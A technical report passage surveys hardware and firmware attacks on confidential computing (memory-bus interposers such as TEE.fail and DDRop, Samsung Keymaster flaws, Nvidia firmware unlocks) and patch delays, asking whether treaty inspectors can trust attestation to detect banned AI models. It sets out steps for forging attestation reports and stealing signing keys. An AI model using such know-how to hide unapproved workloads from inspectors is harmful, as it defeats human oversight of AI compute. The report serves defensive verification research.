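A server's owner can also tamper with the wires between the processor and the memory. Memory modules are small boards that plug into sockets on the motherboard, so anyone who can open the case can insert a circuit, called an interposer, between a module and its socket. Shen and Qin note that attacks on memory are generally easier to carry out than fault injection. The processor runs within its normal limits, and the attacker doesn't have to disturb one instruction without crashing everything else.

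The wires carry data in lines of 64 bytes, along with commands and addresses that specify where the module should read or write. Intel's and AMD's products encrypt the data but not the commands and addresses. Suppose the inspectors' monitoring program keeps a number in memory that starts at 0 and changes to 1 if the server loads an unapproved model. The owner could observe the traffic and record the encrypted number before and after it changes. The owner could also redirect the write by changing its address, so that the 1 is stored somewhere else and the 0 stays. It could record the encrypted 0 and replay it when the program next reads the number. Or it could drop the write, so that the module never stores the 1. In the last three cases, the program reads 0 and reports nothing wrong.

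Encryption does not prevent this, because the old 0 is genuine data and decrypts correctly. A checksum doesn't prevent it either if the owner restores the old checksum along with the old data, as Fakhrzadehgan, Ramrakhyani and colleagues (2022) explain in *SecDDR*. Ruling out the old value requires a guarantee of freshness, meaning that each read returns the value most recently written.

### The counters that early SGX had

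The first SGX processors did guarantee freshness. They kept a counter for each block of enclave memory, incremented it at every write, and mixed it into the encryption. *SecScale* (2024) points out that this amounts to using a new key for each write, so the same data also produced different ciphertext each time the enclave wrote it.

SGX had too many counters to store in the processor, so it kept them in ordinary memory, where an attacker could have restored an old counter together with the old data. To prevent this, SGX arranged the counters in a tree. Each small group of counters had a parent counter in the layer above, and the layers continued up to the top of the tree, which was inside the processor. According to *Streamlining Integrity Tree Updates for Secure Persistent Non-Volatile Memory* (2020), each group carried a checksum that depended on both its own counters and the parent. An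 attacker who restored old data would therefore also have to restore its counter, then the parent, and so on up to the top, which no device on the bus could reach.

The tree slowed programs down more as protected memory grew. Intel engineers described the problem in *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025), which first appeared on the company's website in March 2021. They say that each extra layer lets the tree cover eight times as much memory, but that fetching counters from all the layers uses up memory bandwidth. Cloud customers wanted to put whole applications into enclaves. The server version of SGX raised the limit on protected memory from 512 megabytes to one terabyte, about 2,000 times as much, which would have taken four more layers.

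Intel removed the tree instead, leaving encryption without counters, which adds only a small delay to each memory access. According to a table in the paper, the earlier design protected integrity and prevented replay against an attacker with hardware on the bus, but the new design does neither. The table still lists the new design as protecting confidentiality, with a footnote that this holds only if the attacker sees the encrypted data once, and not while the system is changing it. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX also encrypt large memories without guaranteeing protection against replay by such an attacker.

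### Memory that answers to two addresses

Johnson and colleagues still wanted to keep software attackers out, and their main remaining worry was aliasing, where two addresses refer to the same memory cells. If the processor guards only one of the addresses, an attacker can reach the cells through the other.

BadRAM, published in 2024, gave memory cells on AMD servers a second address, called an alias, using equipment that SecurityWeek priced at $10. Every memory module has a small chip that reports the module's size to the processor at start-up. If someone rewrites this chip so that a 16-gigabyte module reports 32 gigabytes, the processor will start using addresses in the upper half. The module has no cells for those addresses and ignores the extra address bit, so every cell has two addresses. SEV-SNP's ownership table protects the address that belongs to the virtual machine, but the hypervisor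 can overwrite the same cell through the other address.

AMD's bulletin, *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing*, lists the flaw as medium severity. On some non-compliant memory modules, according to the bulletin, an attacker who controls the operating system can exploit the flaw without physical access to the machine. AMD and Intel responded with software fixes, and the processor now checks for aliases at startup.

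In 2025, researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham got around this check with an interposer called Battering RAM, which behaves normally while the machine starts and then redirects traffic. KU Leuven puts its cost at under 50 euros. It let the researchers read and write SGX memory at will. Server SGX uses the same encryption key for all enclaves on a machine, so an attacker can start their own enclave and have the processor decrypt another enclave's data. Johnson and colleagues had described this danger four years earlier and said no hardware could be added to detect such aliases while the machine runs.

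WireTap, from a team at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, appeared at about the same time. Its interposer only recorded the encrypted traffic. The parts cost less than $1,000 second-hand, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that the team extracted a machine's attestation key within 45 minutes.

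Battering RAM and WireTap worked on DDR4, an older type of memory, and Intel described them as specific to its third-generation Xeon processors. Newer servers use DDR5, which is faster and has a different command format, so the attacks might not carry over.

### From encrypted traffic to Intel's signature

That hope ended less than a month later, in October 2025, when most of the WireTap team published *TEE.fail*, an attack on DDR5 servers from both Intel and AMD. Chuang, Seto and colleagues spent less than $1,000. Earlier research had put the price of equipment for recording memory traffic at around $170,000, and companies that relied on enclaves had often argued that such attacks needed a specialised laboratory. The researchers bought outdated logic analysers, which record digital signals, and built the interposer with tweezers and simple soldering irons. They slowed the memory down so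 that the old instruments could keep up.

Their target was the enclave that Intel supplies to certify each machine's quoting enclave. Every SGX and TDX report from the machine depends on this enclave's key, the provisioning certification key. The attack went roughly as follows:

1. Intel requires at least eight memory modules for SGX or TDX, but the equipment could watch only one channel. The researchers worked out which addresses belonged to it and changed the operating system so that the enclave's important data went there.
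2. Data in the processor's cache never crosses the bus, so they kept emptying the cache. They also controlled the enclave's progress, much as in the page-table attacks, so that the recording started at the right moment.
3. They asked for a report, which made the enclave use its key to sign something. The enclave first filled a table with an entry for every possible short group of bits, then went through the signature's secret random number and looked up the entry for each group.
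4. Intel's encryption repeats itself just as AMD's does, so the researchers could build a dictionary of the encrypted table entries and match each lookup against it, which revealed the random number.
5. They calculated the key from the random number and the finished signature.

A toy example shows why the last step is easy. Suppose the random number k is 11, or 1011 in binary, and the table has entries for 00, 01, 10 and 11. The attacker sees the program look up the entry for 10 and then the entry for 11, and so learns k. The signature consists of two public numbers, r and s, and they satisfy

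s × k = h + r × d

where h is a fingerprint of the signed message and d is the private key. If r is 5, s is 4 and h is 9, then 4 × 11 = 9 + 5 × d, and d is 7. Real signatures use numbers of 256 bits and keep only remainders, but the calculation is essentially the same. A single signature is enough.

Intel's service rated the machine fully up to date, and the researchers now had its key. They could approve their own attestation keys and sign any SGX or TDX report on any computer, without an enclave. A register of chips would confine the forgeries to the machine the key came from, but a host could repeat the attack on every server. If each attack took 45 minutes, as with WireTap, ten sets of equipment running continuously could attack 10,000 servers in about a month, not counting time spent installing the equipment.

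Better protection for Intel's own enclaves would not solve the problem. Chuang and colleagues also attacked Secret, a blockchain network that uses SGX to keep its contracts private. All the computers on the network share one master key. Without attacking Intel's enclaves, the researchers took a private key from Secret's enclave on one computer, which gave them the master key and the whole network's private data. An inspectors' program that signs its own log would be vulnerable in the same way.

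On AMD's Zen 5 processors, TEE.fail extracted signing keys from a constant-time encryption library in a confidential virtual machine. Ciphertext hiding did not prevent this because it restricts only the hypervisor. TEE.fail did not extract AMD's attestation key, which stays in the security processor.

### How unprotected GPU work passed attestation

Chuang and colleagues could also use Intel's key to defeat Nvidia's confidential computing without attacking a GPU. As *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* explains, verifiers check the GPU's report together with the CPU's, but the GPU's report is not tied to a particular virtual machine. The CPU's report normally makes up for this, because the approved software in the virtual machine checks the GPU it is actually using.

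The researchers forged the CPU's report and obtained the GPU's report from a genuine Nvidia GPU in a different computer. The random number the verifier sends doesn't prevent this, because the attacker can relay it to that GPU. They tried the attack on dstack, a toolkit for running software in TDX, with one application for programming notebooks and another for chatting with a language model. Both passed Nvidia's attestation while running without any protection. The problem also affects Nvidia's H100, H200, B100 and B200 server GPUs.

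A host state might not need the second computer. It could attach each declared GPU to a virtual machine that runs a banned model, obtain the GPU's report, and send it to the inspectors with a forged CPU report that names the approved program. Every GPU on the inspectors' register would then supply a genuine report, and only the claim about which program was using it would be false.

### DDRop and the missing write

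TEE.fail could read from DDR5 memory but not interfere with it. Battering RAM changed addresses on their way to the module, which is impractical on DDR5 because of its new command format. In September 2026, a team from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google described an interposer that can interfere with DDR5 memory by making it drop writes (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, *DDRop*, 2026). The interposer causes an error in a command, so the module discards the command and sends back an alert. The interposer then suppresses the alert, and the processor carries on as if the write had succeeded.

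The board's parts cost $159 when the team ordered enough for ten, not including assembly or design. The board takes minutes to install and runs at the memory's full speed, whereas TEE.fail's slower memory might have made an inspector suspicious.

On Intel TDX, one dropped write can lead to a forged report. Intel's trusted module manages each confidential virtual machine's page tables, which are stored in ordinary memory and encrypted with that virtual machine's key. When the hypervisor supplies a page for a new table, the module first fills it with empty entries.

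The attacker starts with its own virtual machine and arranges for the page to contain data that will decrypt into table entries the attacker has chosen. The interposer then drops the writes that should have emptied the page, so the trusted module treats the leftover data as a valid table. The virtual machine can then map its memory onto any physical address in the server. De Meulemeester and colleagues report that the attack works every time.

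One of the addresses it can reach holds the virtual machine's control records, including its launch measurement. The researchers started a virtual machine with software of their choice and replaced its measurement with that of a legitimate program. TDX then signed an attestation report containing the false measurement. As with Fabricked on AMD, a host could run a banned model and present a validly signed report without stealing a key, so neither a register of chips nor revocation would help.

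The researchers could also read the memory of other people's virtual machines. They turned on debugging for a victim's machine by overwriting the encrypted debug setting, which again worked half the time. They then copied out the memory in readable form and restored the original setting. The machine kept running throughout, and its attestation status never changed.

### What cryptographic integrity adds

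TDX has two modes for detecting altered memory. The default, logical integrity, essentially records whether protected software wrote a line of memory. This detects a hypervisor that tries to write to the line, but not an interposer that tampers with the data. The optional mode, cryptographic integrity, adds the 28-bit keyed checksum described in Intel's TDX white paper. Intel recommends this mode against attacks that use aliases, such as Battering RAM, and offers it on fifth-generation Xeon processors and the Xeon 6 models with performance cores (Intel, 2025).

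Each virtual machine has its own key, so under cryptographic integrity an attacker can't write to another machine's memory without producing a wrong checksum. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), the team demonstrated stealing another machine's memory and the debugging attack only in the default mode. The forged measurement works in both modes because the attacker changes its own virtual machine's records, so the processor uses the right key and calculates a correct checksum.

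Cryptographic integrity prevents some of the worst results for a cloud customer, but it helps inspectors less, because a host could still start an unapproved program and give it the approved measurement. Inspectors should insist on it anyway, since it would make it harder for the host to edit an approved program after launch.

DDRop also disrupts confidential virtual machines on AMD's SEV-SNP, which lacks freshness too, but it demonstrates forged attestation only on Intel. Fabricked and Mior forged AMD attestation reports without an interposer, so this difference doesn't make AMD's design safer overall.

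| Attack | Hardware | Cost | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (2024) | Module that misstates its size | $10 | Hypervisor can overwrite SEV-SNP memory |
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 interposer that redirects traffic | Under €50 | Reading and writing SGX memory |
| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 interposer that records traffic | Under $1,000 | SGX attestation key |
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | DDR5 interposer that records traffic | Under $1,000 | Intel certification key, used to forge SGX and TDX reports; software keys on AMD |
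| DDRop (September 2026) | DDR5 interposer that drops writes | $159 in parts | Forged measurement on TDX; stale data on SEV-SNP |

### "Out of scope"

The manufacturers do not dispute these results, but say they never promised that their products would withstand such attacks. Intel wrote of WireTap and Battering RAM that its memory encryption offers "limited confidentiality protection, and no integrity or anti-replay protection" against physical attackers, cited the engineers' 2021 paper, and declined to register a vulnerability. Intel kept that position in its announcement *TEE.fail* (2025). In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD repeated that it plans no mitigation for physical attacks on SEV-SNP. Arm gave much the same answer about its own design after learning of Battering RAM, according to Red Hot Cyber.

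This position is consistent, and the companies published the limits before researchers exploited them. Intel says that people relying on a machine should understand how well it is physically protected, and that owners can help by showing which machines are theirs.

Inspectors who followed this advice would find that the party they are checking controls the machine. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes enclaves as separating who runs a chip from who secures it and who controls the data. If the chip is secure only when its operator does not attack it, that separation is gone, and the chip's report gives inspectors no more assurance than trusting the operator would.

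The closest commercial parallel is blockchain networks that let anyone join with a machine that passes attestation, regardless of its location. Chuang and colleagues broke several of these networks, including BuilderNet, where a dishonest operator could have traded ahead of other users undetected. Some networks have since started to require proof that a machine is in a trusted cloud data centre, which a host state's own building is not, by definition.

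De Meulemeester and colleagues list ways an attacker might get the brief physical access that DDRop needs, including a rogue technician, tampering during delivery and a government order. A host state would need none of these, because it already has access to its own servers. Its main difficulty would be inspections. The interposer has to be in the server when the host starts the rogue virtual machine, so inspectors who opened the case then might find it. The host might therefore prefer a memory module with the extra circuitry built in, which Fakhrzadehgan and colleagues include among the threats that memory protection should cover. To guard against such modules, inspectors would have to take the host's modules apart or supply their own.

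### A repair inside the memory chips

Intel told Chuang and colleagues that microcode cannot change the memory encryption in existing processors. A fix therefore needs new hardware, and the obvious option is to bring back the integrity tree. Fakhrzadehgan and colleagues simulated a tree compatible with the encryption in today's servers and found that it slowed programs by 38.8%. Trees are still practical for a small area of memory. A program that checks hashes and signs a log might fit in such an area, as early SGX enclaves did, but a large AI model would not.

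SecDDR, a proposed defense, gives the processor and the memory module matching counters that advance with every transfer. The processor encrypts each line's checksum with the current count before sending it, and the module uses its own count to decrypt it. A replayed line arrives with a checksum from an earlier count and fails the check. If an interposer drops a write, as DDRop does, the module's counter falls behind and every later read fails. A second, shorter code covers the address, so the module can detect most redirected writes. An attacker guessing that code would succeed once in 65,536 attempts, and the failed guesses would cause a burst of errors.

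In simulations, this design slowed programs by less than 1% compared with encryption alone. It would add under 5% to the memory's power use and less than 1.5 square millimetres of circuitry to a memory chip. Those numbers come from a model of a small four-core computer. The design is not yet in use, because it requires memory manufacturers to build security logic and a secret key into some of their chips. They would have to agree on a standard with the processor companies, and inspectors would have to trust one more set of manufacturers with keys.

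Freshness checks alone would not stop TEE.fail, which only reads data. Stopping it requires encryption that gives a different result each time the same data is written, as early SGX had. SecDDR can work with such encryption, and in simulation that version ran about 8% slower than the version with today's encryption. SecDDR assumes that an attacker will not open up the chips, because removing layers of a working chip and tapping connections thousands of times thinner than a wire is far harder than placing a board in a socket. A state with its own semiconductor laboratories might attempt it, at much greater cost.

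## Firmware flaws in Arm TrustZone and in AI accelerators

Arm has built TrustZone into its main processors since 2004. TrustZone divides the processor into a normal world, where Android and its apps run, and a secure world. Chip and phone makers supply most of the software in the secure world. They choose or write its trusted operating system and the trusted apps that handle fingerprints, payments and encryption keys. A small program called the secure monitor switches the processor between the two worlds.

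Trusted apps must accept requests from Android. If an app mishandles a request, an attacker who controls Android may be able to take over the app. The partition doesn't help then, because the attacker's code is already running on the protected side. Fault attacks such as CLKSCREW also work on TrustZone, but most of its known flaws are ordinary programming errors in privileged software.

### What 207 bug reports showed

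*SoK* (Cerdeira, Santos and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 207 bug reports from 2013 to mid-2018, mostly on systems by Qualcomm, Trustonic, Huawei, Nvidia and Linaro. Public databases listed 124 of these flaws, 53 of them (43%) rated critical, which usually means an attacker can take over the secure world, Android or both. The critical share for Linux over the same period was 15%. But 52 of the 53 critical flaws were in Qualcomm's system, and the researchers caution that Qualcomm may have reported its flaws more diligently.

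About two-thirds of the classified bugs were failures to check data properly, such as copying a message into memory without checking that it fits. Another quarter were mistakes in implementing the design, such as misconfiguring memory protection.

Modern operating systems have defences that make such bugs harder to exploit. They put a secret value, called a canary, in front of important data on the stack. An overflow that reaches the data changes the canary first, and the program stops. They also load programs at random addresses, so that an attacker doesn't know where to find useful code. The five TrustZone systems had much weaker defences. None randomised the location of its trusted kernel. Qualcomm's randomised the location of trusted apps, but among only about 512 possible locations, and Trustonic's loaded every app at the same address.

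A bug in one trusted app could also expose the whole phone. Qualcomm's system let any trusted app access Android's memory, including the kernel's. In a 2016 attack, an ordinary program sent malformed input to the trusted app for copy-protected video, took over that app, and used it to control Android's kernel.

The most important gap for inspectors is in attestation. Cerdeira and colleagues point out that TrustZone has no hardware for reporting measurements to a remote party, so software in the secure world has to do it. An attacker who takes over that software can falsify the report.

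### Samsung's key storage

Shakevsky, Ronen and Wool showed in *Trust Dies in Darkness* (2022) how one design mistake exposed protected keys on Samsung phones. When an Android app needs a key, a trusted app called Keymaster generates it, encrypts it and gives the encrypted key to Android to store. Android should never have access to the unencrypted key.

Samsung used AES-GCM, which encrypts data by combining it bit by bit with a stream generated from an encryption key and a second number, the initialisation vector. This is secure only if the same key and vector are never used together twice. On the Galaxy S9, Android could make them repeat because it supplied the app details that determined the key and could also choose the vector.

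Suppose the secret key is 1011 and the stream is 0110.

1. Keymaster combines the two and gives Android 1101. The vector is stored next to it, unencrypted.
2. The attacker asks Keymaster to import a key of the attacker's own, 0011, with the same vector and app details. Keymaster generates the same stream and returns 0101.
3. The attacker combines 0011 with 0101 and gets the stream, 0110.
4. The attacker combines the stream with 1101 and gets the secret key, 1011.

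Samsung added a fresh random value for each key in the S10, S20 and S21, which would have stopped the attack. But Keymaster still supported an older format without that value, and Android could request it with a single parameter. The researchers found nothing in Android that used this option. An attacker who controlled Android could make Keymaster create every new key in the old format, and software updates would preserve that format. Keys already stored in the new format stayed safe.

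The two flaws affected about 100 million devices. Samsung patched the flaws in August and October 2021. Its phones had been certified against standard security requirements for mobile devices. But the design was secret, so Shakevsky and colleagues had to reverse-engineer it from 26 firmware versions.

Attestation did not reveal the problem. A website can ask a phone for a certificate, backed by Google, showing that secure hardware generated a login key. Keymaster issued valid certificates for keys in the vulnerable format. The researchers extracted one such key and used it to log in to a demonstration server without the user's consent. The certificate was accurate about the key's origin, but the attacker had a copy of the key. If an inspectors' program kept its signing key this way, the host could forge the program's logs, and the key's certificate would remain valid.

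### Reinstalling old software

Attackers can often downgrade a phone more simply, by installing an old trusted app with a known bug. Android stores trusted apps in its own file system, and the secure world checks the manufacturer's signature before loading them. The old version's signature remains valid after the manufacturer fixes the bug.

To prevent this, the phone can keep a record in protected storage of each app's highest version number so far and refuse anything lower. This works only if the manufacturer raises the number after a security fix. In *Spill the TeA* (2024), Busch, Mao and Payer checked 35,541 trusted apps from 1,330 firmware releases by the five most common phone brands. Using 37 known vulnerabilities, they found 2,582 cases in which a phone would still accept a vulnerable version, 265 of them on the latest firmware. They also broke into two major TrustZone systems on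 fully updated phones.

Samsung replied that models released after the Galaxy S22 had the protection but that the company could not add it to the phones in question. The other companies the researchers contacted had not answered.

Busch and colleagues also found that using the protection inconsistently could do harm. When the version number goes up on one model, attackers can infer that the previous version probably had a serious flaw, and can then exploit that flaw on models that still accept that version.

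A phone thief has to break into Android before trying these attacks, but a host state controls the normal world on its own machines from the start and can keep every signed version ever released. AMD's versioned keys show when firmware is old, as long as the root secret is safe, but TrustZone has no hardware equivalent.

### Unlocking Nvidia's mining card

AI accelerators also run signed firmware. In 2026, owners of one Nvidia card, the CMP 170HX, used a firmware flaw to remove limits Nvidia had imposed. Nvidia released the card in 2021 for mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. It contains the same chip as the A100, Nvidia's data-centre accelerator at the time, but Nvidia limited its memory to 8 or 10 gigabytes and slowed many calculations. *All GB/s without FLOPS*, an earlier review by an owner, described getting around the limits with modified firmware as unlikely because Nvidia signs the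 firmware.

In August 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia crypto mining GPUs hacked to restore locked-away VRAM* reported on a program that raised the memory of the 8-gigabyte card to 64 gigabytes. In September, Petri Krohn explained an unlocking method at MRMCD, a German hacker conference. The talk's abstract, MRMCD's *FACEB13D exploit* (2026), describes these steps:

1. **Finding the source of the limits.** The team loaded the mining card's firmware onto a sample A100 and concluded that firmware, not permanent changes to the chip, imposed the limits on memory and speed.
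2. **Reading the code.** Nvidia ships a production version and a debug version of each piece of firmware, encrypted with different keys. Some of the firmware used a weak encryption mode in which identical blocks of data look identical after encryption, so blank space at the end of the code showed up as a repeating pattern. This let the team test guesses for the debug key, which turned out to be a rearrangement of a well-known constant. The production key stayed secret, but the code in both versions was the same.
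3. **Finding a bug.** A small program on the GPU's security processor checks Nvidia's signature on a larger piece of firmware. It did not check the length of that signature. An oversized one overwrote most of the processor's working memory, including the canary that should have revealed the overflow.
4. **Removing the limits.** The overflow let the team run fragments of Nvidia's own code in an order of their choosing. These fragments unlocked the registers that restricted memory and speed, and the computer could then change them.

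The flaw was in a program Nvidia had signed, so the team did not need to forge Nvidia's signature. They report enabling 64 gigabytes of memory and 200 trillion calculations per second (200 TFLOPS) in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI. *Cheaper way to go 1T vram(170hx + 4 sparks)*, a post on Nvidia's developer forum, reports about 163 TFLOPS per card from a July benchmark of eight unlocked cards. One common type of 32-bit calculation ran 32 times as fast as on a locked card, but 8-bit calculations were still restricted.

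*Using voltage glitching to unleash the A100 in my mining card* (Kate, 2026) describes another method, which followed in November. Kate disturbed the chip's voltage to blow fuses of her choice. In a secure design, a blown fuse should only ever add restrictions, but on this chip some blown fuses removed them. Kate unlocked up to 80 gigabytes of memory. Her card also ran about 1.2 times as fast as a retail A100, because Nvidia leaves some working cores switched off in every A100 it sells. Ernicke reports in *Nvidia-Mining-GPU* that nine of the ten cards she examined yielded the full 80 gigabytes. Other owners have since reproduced the result, according to *NVIDIA CMP 170HX* (Popular AI, 2026).

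This is a close precedent for treaty proposals that would limit what a chip can do in its owner's hands, for example by making it refuse unapproved firmware. Nvidia designed the chip, signed its firmware and had a commercial reason to keep the cheap card from replacing an expensive one, but owners with enough time still unlocked it. Inspectors who estimated a data centre's capacity from the official specifications of such cards could have been wrong by a factor of eight on memory alone. Popular AI notes that the software unlock is reversible, so a host could undo it before an inspection.

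The limits lasted about five years, but that is weak evidence of their strength, because few people had much reason to attack them until AI demand and a memory shortage made the cards valuable. However, the CMP 170HX is from a generation older than Nvidia's confidential computing mode, and later products may not have the same flaw. Nvidia may also have put less effort into protecting a mining card than it would into enforcing a treaty.

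### How much of Nvidia's firmware outsiders can inspect

Nvidia's confidential computing mode relies on newer versions of the same kinds of security processor. Outside researchers have published two reviews of it. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) found that users can turn the mode on without changing their applications, but that it requires several dedicated hardware components and substantial changes to Nvidia's drivers. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* had to reconstruct how these parts fit together, because Nvidia's public documents show some of the security processors only as boxes in diagrams, and the patents give more detail, but in broad legal terms.

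Outsiders can therefore observe much of what passes between Nvidia's published kernel drivers and the GPU, but they cannot check most of the firmware that enforces the protection. The attack that made unprotected GPU work pass Nvidia's attestation used a stolen Intel key, so it is no evidence about the quality of this firmware.

The software outsiders can examine is large and has many flaws. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026), a Japanese news report, counted 98 vulnerabilities in Nvidia's September security bulletin for its GPU display driver, 63 of them rated high. Some were in firmware. Which ones matter depends on how a customer uses the GPU, and many may be irrelevant to confidential computing. But confidential mode relies on this driver, so inspectors have to trust it.

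### What Arm's newer design changes

Koutroumpouchos, Ntantogian and Xenakis (2021) blamed TrustZone's problems largely on closed code, missing defences and a lack of tools for auditing trusted apps. The Samsung and Nvidia cases support the first point, since secrecy made independent review harder but did not stop determined researchers from reading the code. Manufacturers also use the same signing keys for years, so a flawed program's signature stays valid and the device will run the program unless another check blocks it. If Nvidia fixes its signature checker, for example, an owner can keep using the old one unless the GPU blocks it.

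Arm introduced its Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) in 2021 to protect whole virtual machines. CCA adds two worlds to TrustZone's two (Schulze, Holz and Freiling, *CCX*, 2026). Confidential virtual machines run in the realm world, and the monitor moves to its own root world. A table assigns each page of memory to one of the four worlds, and only the monitor can change the table. Software in the secure world cannot read realm memory, so a buggy fingerprint app could no longer expose a confidential virtual machine by itself.

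CCA also attests the platform's firmware, which lets inspectors reject versions with known flaws. This improves on TrustZone, though it depends on each manufacturer protecting the attestation key and reporting versions correctly. CCA does not require manufacturers to publish their firmware.

No CCA hardware was publicly available in May 2026, so Schulze and colleagues used an emulator and a development board. The small number of published breaks of CCA is therefore weak evidence that it is secure. CCA still depends on the monitor for its protection, though inspectors could at least review the monitor's code if manufacturers used Arm's published reference version. In the TrustZone systems that Cerdeira and colleagues studied, that version had about 100,000 lines of code, compared with 15 million for Linux. It also had a serious bug in a check that was supposed to detect overflows.

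## How quickly flaws were found, patched or left open

A hardware flaw exists from the day the manufacturer ships the chip, but inspectors can act on it only much later. First someone has to discover it. Academic researchers usually report it privately to the vendor and agree to an embargo, keeping the flaw secret while the vendor writes new microcode or firmware. A processor loses its microcode update when it loses power, so the update has to be reloaded at every start. Intel can't rely on the operating system to do this, because SGX is designed on the assumption that the operating system is hostile. Instead, Intel sends the microcode to server and motherboard makers, who add it to the BIOS, the firmware that starts the machine. The owner then has to install the new BIOS. Finally, the vendor changes its attestation rules so that unpatched machines fail attestation.

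Inspectors care most about the last step, which can come long after the flaw is public. *How Stuff Gets eXposed*, a website by a team that studied SGX updates, gives the dates for ÆPIC Leak, the 2022 flaw that exposed SGX attestation keys within seconds:

- **5 December 2021:** The discoverers told Intel.
- **9 August 2022:** They published the attack, and anyone could download the code.
- **29 November 2022:** Intel's attestation service began to reject unpatched machines. Some popular servers and desktops had to wait until January 2023.

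Intel knew about the flaw for 247 days before it became public, and verifiers had to wait at least another 112 days before attestation could exclude vulnerable machines. Intel had originally planned to delay this until March 2023. It delays such changes to give hardware makers and owners time to update, because enforcing them immediately would exclude honest owners whose hardware makers have not yet released a fix.

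### The SGX.Fail survey

In *SGX.Fail*, van Schaik, Seto and colleagues (2022) measured how long hardware makers take to release security fixes. They downloaded every BIOS update they could find from ASRock, Dell, Gigabyte, HP, Lenovo and MSI, and extracted about 173,000 microcode updates. About 5,300 of these were the first fix on a particular product for one of six well-known SGX vulnerabilities.

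The typical maker took 52 days after a flaw became public to release updates for half of its products. HP took 25 days and Lenovo 125. Some products had a fix before the flaw was public, while others waited many months or never got one. These figures include only products that eventually received a fix, so the true figures are probably worse. They also cover the time until an update became available, not until owners installed it. In an earlier study of software flaws, 78.8% had a fix by the day they became public.

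Across all microcode updates, whether or not they fixed a security flaw, the median delay was 61 days for Intel and 98 for AMD. The slowest maker took 329 days for Intel and 1,043 for AMD, although the researchers suspect their method inflated the AMD figure.

A host state with 10,000 identical servers could probably get an update faster than the owner of an old laptop. But it could also blame the server maker for a delay, and the survey suggests inspectors would often find that plausible.

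In autumn 2022, the researchers bought a server vulnerable to ÆPIC Leak and connected it to Secret, the blockchain network that shares one master key among all its members' enclaves. Intel's service still rated the server as trusted two months after the flaw became public, so the network gave its enclave a copy of the key. The researchers extracted the key, which could decrypt every private transaction since the network began.

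Secret stopped accepting new machines on 4 October 2022, three days after the researchers reported the problem. But anyone who had already joined with a vulnerable machine had an encrypted copy of the master key on disk and could extract the key at any time. Secret's developers estimated that 4% of the machines registered by then were potentially vulnerable, but *How Stuff Gets eXposed* notes that an attacker could have prepared without registering. Secret also had no easy way to change the key. Treaty inspectors would face the same problem if their program kept one log-signing key for years, so they should be able to replace it after each serious flaw.

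The second target was PowerDVD, a program that uses SGX to protect the keys for playing high-definition Blu-ray discs. Its maker had decided to accept outdated machines because few people would update their BIOS to watch a film. The researchers used the Foreshadow attack, by then four years old, to extract an attestation key from an unpatched laptop processor. They used that key to pass off a fake enclave as genuine and extracted the disc keys.

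### Ten flaws and their dates

The table below gives the launch year of the protected product, although some flaws affect only later chips. "By" marks the latest date the vendor could have learned of the flaw.

| Flaw | Product and launch | Reported to vendor | Made public | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreshadow | SGX, 2015 | January 2018 | August 2018 | Microcode, by August 2018 |
| Plundervolt | SGX, 2015 | June 2019 | December 2019 | Microcode and BIOS, December 2019 |
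| Downfall | SGX, 2015 | August 2022 | August 2023 | Microcode, August 2023 |
| CacheWarp | SEV-SNP, 2021 | By November 2023 | November 2023 | Microcode, November 2023 |
| EntrySign | SEV-SNP, 2021 | September 2024 | February 2025 | Microcode and firmware, from December 2024 |
| TEE.fail | SEV-SNP, 2021; TDX, 2023 | By October 2025 | October 2025 | None for existing chips |
| MilanLaunchy | SEV-SNP, 2021 | January 2026 | May 2026 | Higher version number since 2021; boot ROM cannot change |
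| Skyfall | SEV-SNP, 2021 | By August 2026 | November 2026 | Microcode, August 2026; platform firmware planned for November |
| Mior | SEV-SNP, 2021 | By August 2026 | November 2026 | Firmware, August 2026; platform firmware planned for December |
| DDRop | SEV-SNP, 2021; TDX, 2023 | By September 2026 | September 2026 | Guaranteed freshness needs new hardware |

Mior and Skyfall show how a fix can exist without reaching most machines. According to The Hacker News, AMD's firmware for Mior and microcode for Skyfall were dated 12 August 2026, three months before both attacks became public in the second week of November. AMD planned to give server makers the platform firmware, the package they build into a BIOS, in November for Skyfall and in December for Mior. Mior was therefore public before server makers had the complete package. If they then take 98 days, the median for AMD microcode in SGX.Fail,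 a typical product will get its Mior update in March or early April 2027. Some owners may not have to wait, because AMD also lets them load new firmware and microcode into a running machine.

AMD handled Fabricked, the similar attack on its processors' internal network, in a more orderly way. Tom's Hardware reports that the researchers told the company in August 2025. AMD dates its fixes for standard server processors between 26 November and 15 December 2025, and it published the bulletin on 14 April 2026, so server makers had about four months to prepare. StackWarp followed a similar pattern. The Hacker News (2026) reports that microcode fixes came out in July and October 2025 and the flaw was published in January 2026.

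This kind of silence protects cloud customers from outside attackers, but it could put treaty inspectors at a disadvantage. A host state with its own server industry might receive the new firmware early, compare it with the old version, and work out which flaw AMD had repaired. The inspectors would not yet know to reject the old version. They could avoid this only if vendors also informed them under embargo.

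### Patched, fixed in new silicon, or declined

Most of the software attacks ended with a patch that inspectors can check for. For the Fabricked attack, AMD lists the lowest firmware version a patched machine should report: 29 on Zen 3, 28 on Zen 4 and 5 on Zen 5. Zen 3 machines must also report an extra bit showing that the fix is active. Some patches come from outside the chipmaker. AMD and Intel both concluded that the interrupt attacks of 2024 exploited a flaw in Linux, according to SecurityWeek, and Linux developers fixed it.

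Installing a patch can require work at several levels. In November 2026, Google Cloud warned of three flaws in AMD's Zen 5 servers that could leak data between programs in a virtual machine. Customers had to update their operating systems, then fully stop and restart each virtual machine (The Hacker News, *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data*, 2026). A treaty would need to specify who confirms such restarts on thousands of servers.

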